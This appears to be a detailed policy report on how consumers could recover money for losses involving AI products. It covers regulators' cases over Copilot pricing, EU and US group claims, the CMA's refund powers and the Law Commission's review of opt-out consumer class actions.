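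The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case on 26 June. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers fragmented information and moved them to a more expensive plan by default. It is also considering whether this was an "aggressive" practice, meaning one that unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice. That goes further than the Australian complaint, because a company could give accurate information and still pressure its customers unfairly.

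New Zealand's regulator wrote to Microsoft instead of suing. Consumer NZ, a consumer organisation, later reported that, based on its members' accounts, Microsoft had not changed how it presented the plans there.

| Country | What the regulator did | Time since the price rise | Money for subscribers by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sued in October 2025 | 12 months | Refund for those who switched plans |
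| Italy | Opened an investigation in June 2026 | About 17 months | None ordered |
| UK | Opened an investigation in July 2026 | About 18 months | None ordered |

The timing strongly suggests that the Australian lawsuit led to the refund offer. Microsoft had been charging the higher prices there for a year and changed its position within ten days of being sued. But the price rise also came to Australia first, and the ACCC had customers' complaints to work from. A British or Italian case might still get customers a better result, since an order could require automatic refunds.

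### Group claims in the European Union

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers. Most of these "qualified entities" are consumer associations or public bodies. They can ask a court to stop a practice, or to order compensation, repairs, a lower price or a refund.

A claim must concern one of the EU laws listed in the directive's first annex. These include the rules on unfair selling, unfair contract terms, data protection and product liability. An Italian or German consumer association could therefore sue for refunds over how Microsoft presented Copilot, without having to prove that Microsoft dominated a market.

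Article 110 of the EU's AI Act added that Act to the list. Consumer groups can now use the procedure if, for example, a company breaks the ban on seriously harmful manipulation by AI or fails to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Getting money is harder because the directive creates no new right to compensation and the AI Act gives users no general right to damages. Someone who didn't know a chatbot was a machine would still have to show a loss and find another law that compensates for it. The older rules on unfair selling are more useful for overcharging and exaggerated advertising.

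Each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The Netherlands includes Dutch residents unless they opt out, and it allows these claims outside competition law too. Germany requires people to sign up, but registration is free and they don't need their own lawyer.

Requiring people to sign up can work when individual losses are large. Under an earlier German procedure, Volkswagen's 2020 settlement with the consumer federation over diesel emissions offered about 260,000 car owners between €1,350 and €6,257 each. A Copilot subscriber has much less reason to register, so a Dutch claim would probably cover far more of the loss than a German one.

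The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like Britain's 1987 Act, it makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in some cases, can presume that the product was defective. That should help AI customers, who can't see how the system works.

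Under the directive, people can also claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted private data. The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage, which left out most small losses, and the directive removes that threshold. But, like the Law Commission's proposals for Britain, it doesn't cover ordinary financial loss.

European consumer groups have so far had more success taking AI companies to court than getting money from them. In May 2025 the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused an interim order, partly because it thought that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and that users could object. The case did not concern compensation.

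Regulators have made some progress on wrong answers. In June 2025 the Italian authority opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, over whether it warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case. These warnings may prevent some future losses, but they don't repay anyone who has already lost money by following a wrong answer.

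### Class actions in the United States

American consumers can bring opt-out class actions under consumer and privacy law as well as competition law, and each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result. For example, after Apple delayed its new version of Siri, iPhone buyers sued in California under state laws against misleading advertising.

One of the largest settlements over an AI feature involved Facebook's "Tag Suggestions", which used face recognition to suggest who was in a photograph. Illinois users sued in 2015 under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting face data. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a careless breach and $5,000 for a reckless one, so users didn't have to prove that they had lost money. Richard Lloyd's claim against Google failed in England because he had no such fixed sum to claim.

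Facebook agreed to pay $650 million. Nearly 1.6 million people claimed, about 22 per cent of the class, and they received roughly $400 each in 2022, seven years after the case began. The claim rate was far higher than in the British train fares case, but the payment was also more than ten times as large, and Facebook could contact the class through its own service.

The Siri voice recordings case involved something closer to a small, unnoticed loss. Users accused Apple of recording private conversations when Siri switched on by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million, with up to $20 for each device. Claimants had to swear that Siri had switched on during a conversation they meant to keep private. This excluded anyone who had never noticed Siri switching on, and Apple could hardly check the other claims.

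Many companies also avoid class actions by including terms that require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator, and American courts usually enforce these terms. Microsoft's and OpenAI's terms for American consumers contain such clauses, so an American subscriber might have less chance of joining a group claim over Copilot than one in the Netherlands. English law treats compulsory arbitration clauses as unfair to consumers for claims of up to £5,000, which covers nearly all the losses discussed here.

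### Regulators and group claims compared

**Speed.** An opt-out claim takes about five years to reach judgment. Regulators can be much faster when a company admits the breach, as StubHub did. The CMA's *StubHub* (2025) case page shows that the investigation opened on 17 November 2025, seven months before the refund order. Regulators are much slower when a company fights. The ACCC's case against Microsoft had no trial date after a year. *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the ACCC's case against the supermarket chain, which began in 2024, reached a ruling on liability on 4 December 2026, with penalties still to be decided.

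Taxpayers pay for the CMA's investigation, and customers keep their whole refund instead of sharing it with lawyers, insurers and a funder. This makes a regulator the only realistic way to recover a total loss of a few million pounds. The CMA's fines go to the Treasury, though, and so far have totalled about three times the refunds.

The CMA can deal with misleading omissions, false advertising and unfair terms, which the Tribunal can hear only if they also breach competition law. The CMA can't use its consumer powers for businesses that bought the same product, so a florist who paid too much for AI software would have to sue alone. Under its enforcement guidance, the CMA gives priority to systemic problems, important legal precedents and cases with a strong need for deterrence or compensation. It might never pursue a chatbot company that overcharged 20,000 people by £10 each.

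A regulator doesn't need a return on its investment, so it has no reason to prefer large claims or a quick settlement that repays a funder. But ministers can influence it. In January 2025 they replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. A class representative can sue a company that the government is trying to attract, but has to satisfy a funder, who will usually care more about the size of the damages than about AI policy.

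Australia combines the two methods. The Federal Court decided the ACCC's case against Woolworths and an opt-out class action led by a customer, Robbie Whittome, in a single judgment. It found that the supermarket's discount labels were misleading because Woolworths had not charged the higher "was" price for a reasonable period. The regulator can now seek penalties and the class can pursue compensation without a second trial on whether the labels were misleading. British shoppers could not bring a class action like this in the Tribunal.

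### When a regulator does not act

A customer can report a company to the CMA but can't make it investigate. Some organisations, including Which? and Citizens Advice, can file a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA must say within 90 days what it proposes to do, but it may decide to do nothing. Judges can review whether that decision was lawful, but they are reluctant to tell a regulator how to use its budget.

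In competition law, a class representative can bring a claim without the regulator, and most do, but consumer law has no equivalent. If the CMA closed its Microsoft investigation without a finding, a subscriber would have only a weak individual claim over £25 a year. New Zealand's experience suggests that a polite letter may not be enough either.

### Should the CMA order redress in competition cases too?

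The government's July 2026 consultation proposes letting the CMA direct companies that break competition law to compensate their victims, much as it already does under consumer law. Under competition law, the CMA can currently only approve compensation schemes that companies offer voluntarily, and companies that expect few people to sue have little reason to offer one.

Without such a power, money from a competition case may not go to the customers affected. In 2025 seven housebuilders agreed to pay £100 million towards affordable housing to end a CMA investigation into whether they had shared sensitive information. They admitted no breach, and none of the money went to the people who had bought their houses.

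A power to direct redress would work well for a simple overcharge by a company with good records. If the CMA found that a dominant software company had unlawfully tied an AI assistant to its subscription, it could order a credit to every affected account within months of the decision. Customers wouldn't have to wait for a follow-on claim or share the money with a funder.

It would work badly where the customers are several steps away from the wrongdoer. In the salmon case, the CMA would have to estimate how much supermarkets had passed on to shoppers and then find the shoppers, which is the same difficult work the Tribunal faces. The extra work could also slow infringement decisions, and a company might be less willing to confess to a cartel if a compensation order followed automatically.

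The biggest limitation is the number of cases, because a power to order redress can be used only after the CMA has found a breach. Calculating refunds would also take economists' time that the CMA could spend on new investigations, which raises the old worry about drawing the regulator away from catching cartels.

Ministers would also have to decide whether a directed payment ends people's right to sue. If it did, a company could save a lot by persuading the CMA to accept a low estimate of people's losses. If it didn't, the company could pay under the order and then face a claim for the rest. Deducting the first payment from any later damages would prevent the company from paying twice and still let a class representative challenge an estimate that was too low.

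## Should opt-out claims be extended to consumer law?

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA power to order refunds but did not extend opt-out claims to consumer law. In November 2023 Sir Robert Buckland, a Conservative MP and former Lord Chancellor, proposed letting people claim damages in the Tribunal for breaches of the Act's consumer rules, which cover misleading selling, subscriptions and savings schemes. Ministers opposed the idea.

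### The Buckland amendment

Buckland's very short amendment would have added the consumer part of the bill to section 47A of the Competition Act 1998, which lists the breaches of law that people can bring claims about in the Tribunal. A representative can combine section 47A claims under section 47B, so the amendment would have allowed opt-out consumer claims.

Buckland hardly mentioned group claims when he spoke. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2023), which reproduces the official record, he presented the amendment mainly as a better way to deal with subscription traps. The bill contained detailed rules on cancelling subscriptions, and he thought a general right to damages would be simpler and harder to misread. He also declared an interest as an adviser in a group claim over cryptocurrency in the Tribunal.

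Kevin Hollinrake, the minister, refused the amendment because the bill already let consumers claim over some breaches, and public enforcers could seek money for them over others (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, 2023). Neither route would reliably help a subscriber whose supplier never mentioned a cheaper plan, because customers can't sue over an omission like that and a regulator may decide not to act. Hollinrake read the amendment as covering every breach of the consumer rules, so it might have given those subscribers a claim.

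Linklaters, a law firm that mostly advises large companies, warned in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* that the amendment would have exposed any business selling to consumers, whatever its size, to opt-out claims. This is true, and it is the main difference from the present regime, in which a company acting alone has to be dominant before anyone can bring a claim against it.

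### Lord Etherton's narrower attempt

In the House of Lords, Lord Etherton, a former head of civil justice in England and Wales, tried to make a more modest change. The 2024 Act lets the CMA set special rules for the most powerful technology companies, and people who lose money when a company breaks those rules can sue. Etherton wanted to let them sue as an opt-out class. He also wanted ministers to review within a year which other kinds of claim might suit the procedure.

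In Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024), Etherton argued that only "billionaires and other wealthy businesses" could afford to sue such companies alone. He compared this barrier to the fees that the government once charged for employment tribunal claims. Claims fell by about 66 per cent, and in 2017 the Supreme Court quashed the fees because they kept people out of court. Lord Wolfson, a barrister who declared that he acts for both sides in the Tribunal, told the Lords that Parliament was giving people rights they could never use.

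The minister, Viscount Camrose, said that the government wanted the new system to be "collaborative, but not litigious". He feared that long court cases in its early years would create uncertainty. But he accepted that the CMA could not award damages to individuals under the special rules, and he promised to look at group claims again once the system had been running for a while. He was arguing for delay, since he expected group claims to become important in time.

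In October 2025 the CMA brought Google's general search service, including AI Overviews, under these rules. If Google broke a rule that the CMA had set for AI Overviews, a user who lost £20 as a result could sue Google individually, but could be included in an opt-out claim only if Google had also broken competition law.

### Where reform stands

In July 2026 the government decided to leave the scope of the competition regime unchanged. Some respondents to its review wanted the regime abolished or narrowed, and others wanted it widened. BCLP reports that ministers concluded "more time is needed to get the current regime right". They also complained that consumer claims framed as competition claims make cases more complicated. That is a reason to change the scope, because lawyers frame them like this when they have no other way to bring an opt-out claim.

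Ministers have asked the Law Commission to set out the benefits and risks of class actions for consumer law, and to recommend how they should work if Parliament wants them. Peter Kyle, the Business Secretary, announced in an open letter on 2 April 2026 that the government would "examine and recalibrate" consumer protection, according to TLT's *Beyond the DMCC*. The Commission launched its project on 20 April.

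The Law Commission's *Consumer Class Actions Initial Scoping Questionnaire* (2026) was the first step, and anyone could reply until 30 October. Its five questions included how to get damages to the class and how to keep out speculative claims. Barristers at Crown Office Chambers noted in *How will the Law Commission's consumer class actions project alter the litigation* (2026) that the questions were only about opt-out claims, although the project also covers opt-in claims. The Commission does not plan to quote the replies or say who wrote them, according to Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution*, so the public may never see which companies and funders tried to influence the Commission.

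In *Law Commission launches project on consumer class actions regime*, Slaughter and May expected the main work to start in autumn 2026. The next public step is a consultation paper with provisional proposals. The Commission's launch announcement gives no date for it.

Extending opt-out claims to consumer law would not help anyone soon. The Commission's product liability project is due to take about two years from its terms of reference to its final report. If the consumer project starts in autumn 2026 and takes as long, it will finish in late 2028. Parliament would then have to pass a law. The competition regime opened almost three years after ministers decided to create it, and if the consumer regime took as long, the first claims would start in 2031 and reach judgment around 2036. Someone who overpaid for an AI subscription in 2026 normally has until 2032 to sue for breach of contract,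 so even if the new regime covered past losses, the representative would have about a year to file.

Scotland could allow opt-out consumer claims, including claims by AI subscribers, before Westminster allows them in England. Scottish courts have heard opt-in group claims since 2020, and these aren't confined to competition law. The Civil Litigation (Expenses and Group Proceedings) (Scotland) Act 2018 already allows court rules for opt-out claims, but nobody has made them. The Scottish Civil Justice Council, which drafts the rules, issued a call for evidence on opt-out claims in January 2026 (Riley-Smith, Samuels and colleagues, *Consumer Class Actions*, 2026).

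### The question the Law Commission will not ask

Under the Law Commission's *Consumer Class Actions Project Terms of Reference*, the project is about procedure and won't consider whether consumers' existing rights, including their rights to redress, are sufficient. A class action is a way to enforce many people's rights at once, so it can't help people who have no right to enforce.

This limit matters more for AI than for most products, because so many of the losses fall into gaps in the law:

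| Loss | Customer's right today | What a consumer class action would add |
|---|---|---|
| Paid AI tool much less accurate than described | Money off, or damages | A realistic way to claim |
| Paid tax assistant that gives careless answers | Money off, and perhaps damages for losses the seller should have foreseen | A way to decide whether the seller was careless; each loss still differs |
| Cheaper plan that the seller never mentioned | None for the omission alone | Little, unless the messages were misleading as a whole |
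| Wrong answer from a free general chatbot | A weak negligence claim at best | Almost nothing |
| Personal data used unlawfully for training | Compensation for proven loss or distress | Depends on whether data protection counts as consumer law |

The private right covers only misleading statements and aggressive selling, so it doesn't apply when a seller hides a cheaper plan. This is the most frustrating gap, because opt-out claims are good at collecting losses that are similar in size and recorded in the seller's bills. The Commission can't recommend adding omissions to the right.

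Ministers or Parliament could close the gap. The 2024 Act lets ministers make new regulations on refunds, discounts and damages, as Hollinrake explained to a committee of MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 225*. But the Act limits those rights to misleading statements and aggressive practices, so including omissions would probably take another Act. The Commission's separate product liability project covers rights but not ordinary financial loss. A person who relied on a free chatbot's wrong answer about tax falls outside both projects.

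### The case for consumer class actions

Supporters mainly argue that rights are worthless if nobody can afford to use them. Averty and colleagues, writing for Which?, say that some cases now in the Tribunal would be simpler and cheaper as consumer claims. Which? isn't neutral, since it brings opt-out claims itself and has wanted opt-out consumer claims for years, but lawyers for defendants also make its point about cost. In Conventus Law's *House of Lords shows support for consumer law collective action regime*, Linklaters expects consumer claims to be much simpler, because nobody has to define a market or prove an effect on competition.

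That would change which AI claims are worth bringing. The hypothetical subscription claim, in which 800,000 people each lost £20, was worth £16 million and could not cover a £20 million budget. Suppose a consumer claim over the same loss cost £5 million, the defendant repaid 60 per cent of that, and the funder still took three times its outlay. The funder would take £12 million from the damages, leaving the class £4 million. With a return of 1.5 times, as in the Mastercard case, the class would keep £11.5 million. The £300,000 chatbot claim would still not be worth bringing.

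The Transparency Task Force, which campaigns for fairer financial services, also asks for a wider scope in its *Response to the Department for Business & Trade Call for Evidence* (2025) and urges ministers to resist corporate lobbying. The law firm Hausfeld, which would earn fees from the new claims, told the government in 2021 that there was a "substantial gulf" between private enforcement of competition law and consumer law. It also argued that the claims would deter misconduct, an effect that is as unproven for consumer claims as for competition claims.

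The strongest argument for extending opt-out claims is that regulators have limited capacity. When Hollinrake opposed the Buckland amendment, he told MPs that the CMA's new powers would bring consumers an estimated "tens, or potentially hundreds, of millions of pounds" in direct benefit. The first three refund cases returned about £1.95 million. The powers are new and larger cases may follow, but even ten times that amount each year would be only about £20 million across the whole economy. Wrongdoing online is also hard to identify and prove, as Baroness Kidron told the Lords, according to RPC's *Collective actions under consumer law*.

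### The case against

Businesses worry most about how many of them would face claims. BCLP's *Law Commission announces major new project on collective consumer class actions regime* (2026) predicts a "materially" higher risk of class actions for consumer-facing companies in many sectors. BCLP advises businesses on that risk, but nobody seriously disputes the prediction. Simmons & Simmons' *Law Commission to consider consumer class action regime* reports more than 55 opt-out claims since the Supreme Court's *Merricks* ruling. Those claims were brought under competition law, which mostly reaches dominant companies, while consumer law applies to every seller.

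A small company is in a worse position than Apple or Google. If a start-up with 50,000 customers faced a £3 million claim over its AI tool, defending the claim might cost as much as losing, so the company would be tempted to settle even if it had done nothing wrong. Funders would probably ignore a claim that small, so the claims most likely to bankrupt a start-up are among the least likely to be brought. Such claims would become more likely if litigation costs fell.

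Opponents also say that funders, not consumers, would decide which cases to bring. That is already largely true in the Tribunal. A tougher test for certification and new rules on funding might help, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority is consulting on rules for solicitors who arrange outside funding, according to Mayer Brown. The Class Representatives Network, a group chaired by Walter Merricks, replies that defendants drive up costs too and that the Tribunal should watch their spending more closely, according to Litigation Funding's *Collective response* (2025). The group's members run these claims and so have an interest in the argument, but both complaints can be true.

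The poor payouts so far are the best evidence against extending opt-out claims to consumer law. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a consumer claim is usually against the company that sold the product, which is more likely to know who its customers are.

### What the cost figures measure

The figures from the competition regime are a poor guide to what consumer claims would cost. The largest, CMS's £85.6 billion, is the total that claimants say they are owed. If defendants paid the same share of the amount claimed as Mastercard did in its settlement, they would pay about £1.2 billion. The true figure could be several times higher, since Apple may have to pay about £1.5 billion in one case, but it will be far below £85.6 billion. CMS also sells advice to companies that face these claims.

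The government's 2013 forecast was wrong in the other direction, partly because officials had so few cases to work from. Anyone forecasting opt-out claims under consumer law would have a similar problem, because there are no British ones to count.

Damages and legal costs also need to be counted separately. If a company repays £16 million that it should never have charged, its customers gain what it loses, so the repayment should not be added to the cost to the economy. The lawyers' and experts' time is a real cost, whoever wins. Five claims a year at £5 million for each side would cost £50 million a year. If each side spent the £20 million or more that class representatives now budget, the total would be at least £200 million a year.

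Neither sum includes the effect on products. A company that fears a class action might test its chatbot more carefully, or it might stop the chatbot from answering questions about tax and flights. Some users would lose money on wrong answers, while others would lose a free service that was usually right. The technology companies' trade association, CCIA, emphasises the risk of losing the service, and no study cited in the government's review measures that risk.

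### Which laws would count?

The Law Commission has to decide what counts as a "consumer law claim". Buckland would have included only the consumer part of the 2024 Act, which covers false advertising of an AI tool but not the separate rights in the Consumer Rights Act 2015 over quality and unfair contract terms. Including both would let a representative argue that a tool was badly made as well as badly described.

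Including data protection would bring back cases like *Lloyd v Google*. A new procedure with a single award for the class would remove one obstacle that Richard Lloyd faced, the need to assess four million users individually. But it would not remove the requirement that people have suffered loss or distress. Including negligence would bring in bad advice from chatbots, where class members' claims have the least in common.

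### How strictly should a judge examine the merits early on?

A strict early test would be a small obstacle to a claim about advertised accuracy, because the representative can buy the tool and run it on a few hundred examples before suing. It would be a much larger one to a claim that a company deliberately hid its cheaper plan. The best evidence might be the results of an internal experiment, which only the company has, showing how many customers switched when they saw both plans.

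A court could order limited disclosure before deciding whether a claim can proceed. For an AI product, this might cover the dates of each version, the results of accuracy tests and the number of paying customers. That should cost far less than full disclosure and would help judges throw out bad claims.

### Should AI companies have to keep their records?

Nobody can prove what a chatbot told its users without records of the conversations. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk. Six months is also short when people may have six years to sue.

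Making companies keep everything would be a bad idea. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a store of those conversations would attract hackers. Under data protection law, companies are also expected to delete what they no longer need.

A random sample would be enough for most purposes, since the conversations of 2,000 users per version would give a fairly precise error rate. A company with three million users that released ten versions a year would have to keep the conversations of 20,000 of them, under 1 per cent, and could remove names first. The sample would help to measure a loss by showing how often the chatbot was wrong, but it would not help to distribute damages because it would not show who was harmed.

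### Should courts presume that people relied on a false statement?

At present, a misleading statement must have been a significant factor in the customer's decision to buy, as Hollinrake told MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 224* (2023). This could not realistically be proved for each of two million subscribers. A court could instead presume that everyone who paid after receiving a misleading message relied on it, unless the company showed otherwise.

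In the subscription example, the starting assumption would be that all two million people lost £20 each, or £40 million in total. The true loss was £16 million, because only 40 per cent would have chosen the cheaper plan. The company would have a strong reason to produce its figures on how many customers switch, which only it has. If it had no usable data, it would pay two and a half times the true loss.

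The same presumption would work badly for wrong answers. If a court assumed that all 60,000 people who got one had acted on it and lost £50 each, the total would be £3 million, ten times the real loss. The company couldn't easily disprove the assumption, since it doesn't know what users did next either.

The government is considering a similar approach for competition cases, in which companies that have to set up redress schemes would work from an assumed level of overcharge. BCLP warns that using a single figure for every market could mean paying people too much or too little. The Law Commission may not be able to do the same for consumer law, because whether a customer relied on a statement is part of the right to sue, and the Commission's terms of reference exclude whether those rights are adequate.

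### Should sellers have to pay customers automatically?

A consumer regime could make automatic refunds the default whenever the seller has working payment details. That would answer much of the criticism about payouts. But funders would then prefer claims about subscriptions to claims about free products, and users of a free chatbot would be no better off than they are now.

The rule would need an exception for cases where most customers lost nothing, as in the subscription example. The company could first ask customers which plan they would have chosen, but some would give whichever answer got them £20.

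### Should claims have to wait for a regulator?

The most cautious option is to allow opt-out consumer claims only after the CMA or another enforcer has found a breach. The law would have to make that finding binding on the court, as in competition cases. The representative would then need to prove only the loss, which should make claims cheaper to bring, and businesses would face opt-out claims only over conduct that a regulator had already examined.

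But there would be very few claims. The CMA investigated 14 businesses in the first year of its new powers. The old opt-in regime for competition law had the same restriction, and Which? brought the only claim under it, over the football shirts. Where the CMA orders full refunds, the class would have nothing left to recover, so the procedure would mainly help people the order didn't cover.

Another weakness is that a follow-on claim might have no legal basis. Even if the CMA's investigation found that Microsoft had unlawfully failed to mention its Classic plan, subscribers could not sue over the omission.

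Companies might also become less willing to admit a breach. StubHub saved about £590,000 on its fine by admitting its breach and settling early, but that saving would not be worthwhile if the admission led to a much larger group claim. In competition law, companies that report their own cartel before an investigation begins can escape a fine, but the average number doing so fell from 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight a year in 2022–24, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. The government thinks fear of group claims may be one reason, though the fall could have other causes. The CMA has told ministers that public and private enforcement need to work well together. Deducting any refunds already paid from later damages would reduce the risk of admitting a breach, because the company would not pay for the same loss twice.
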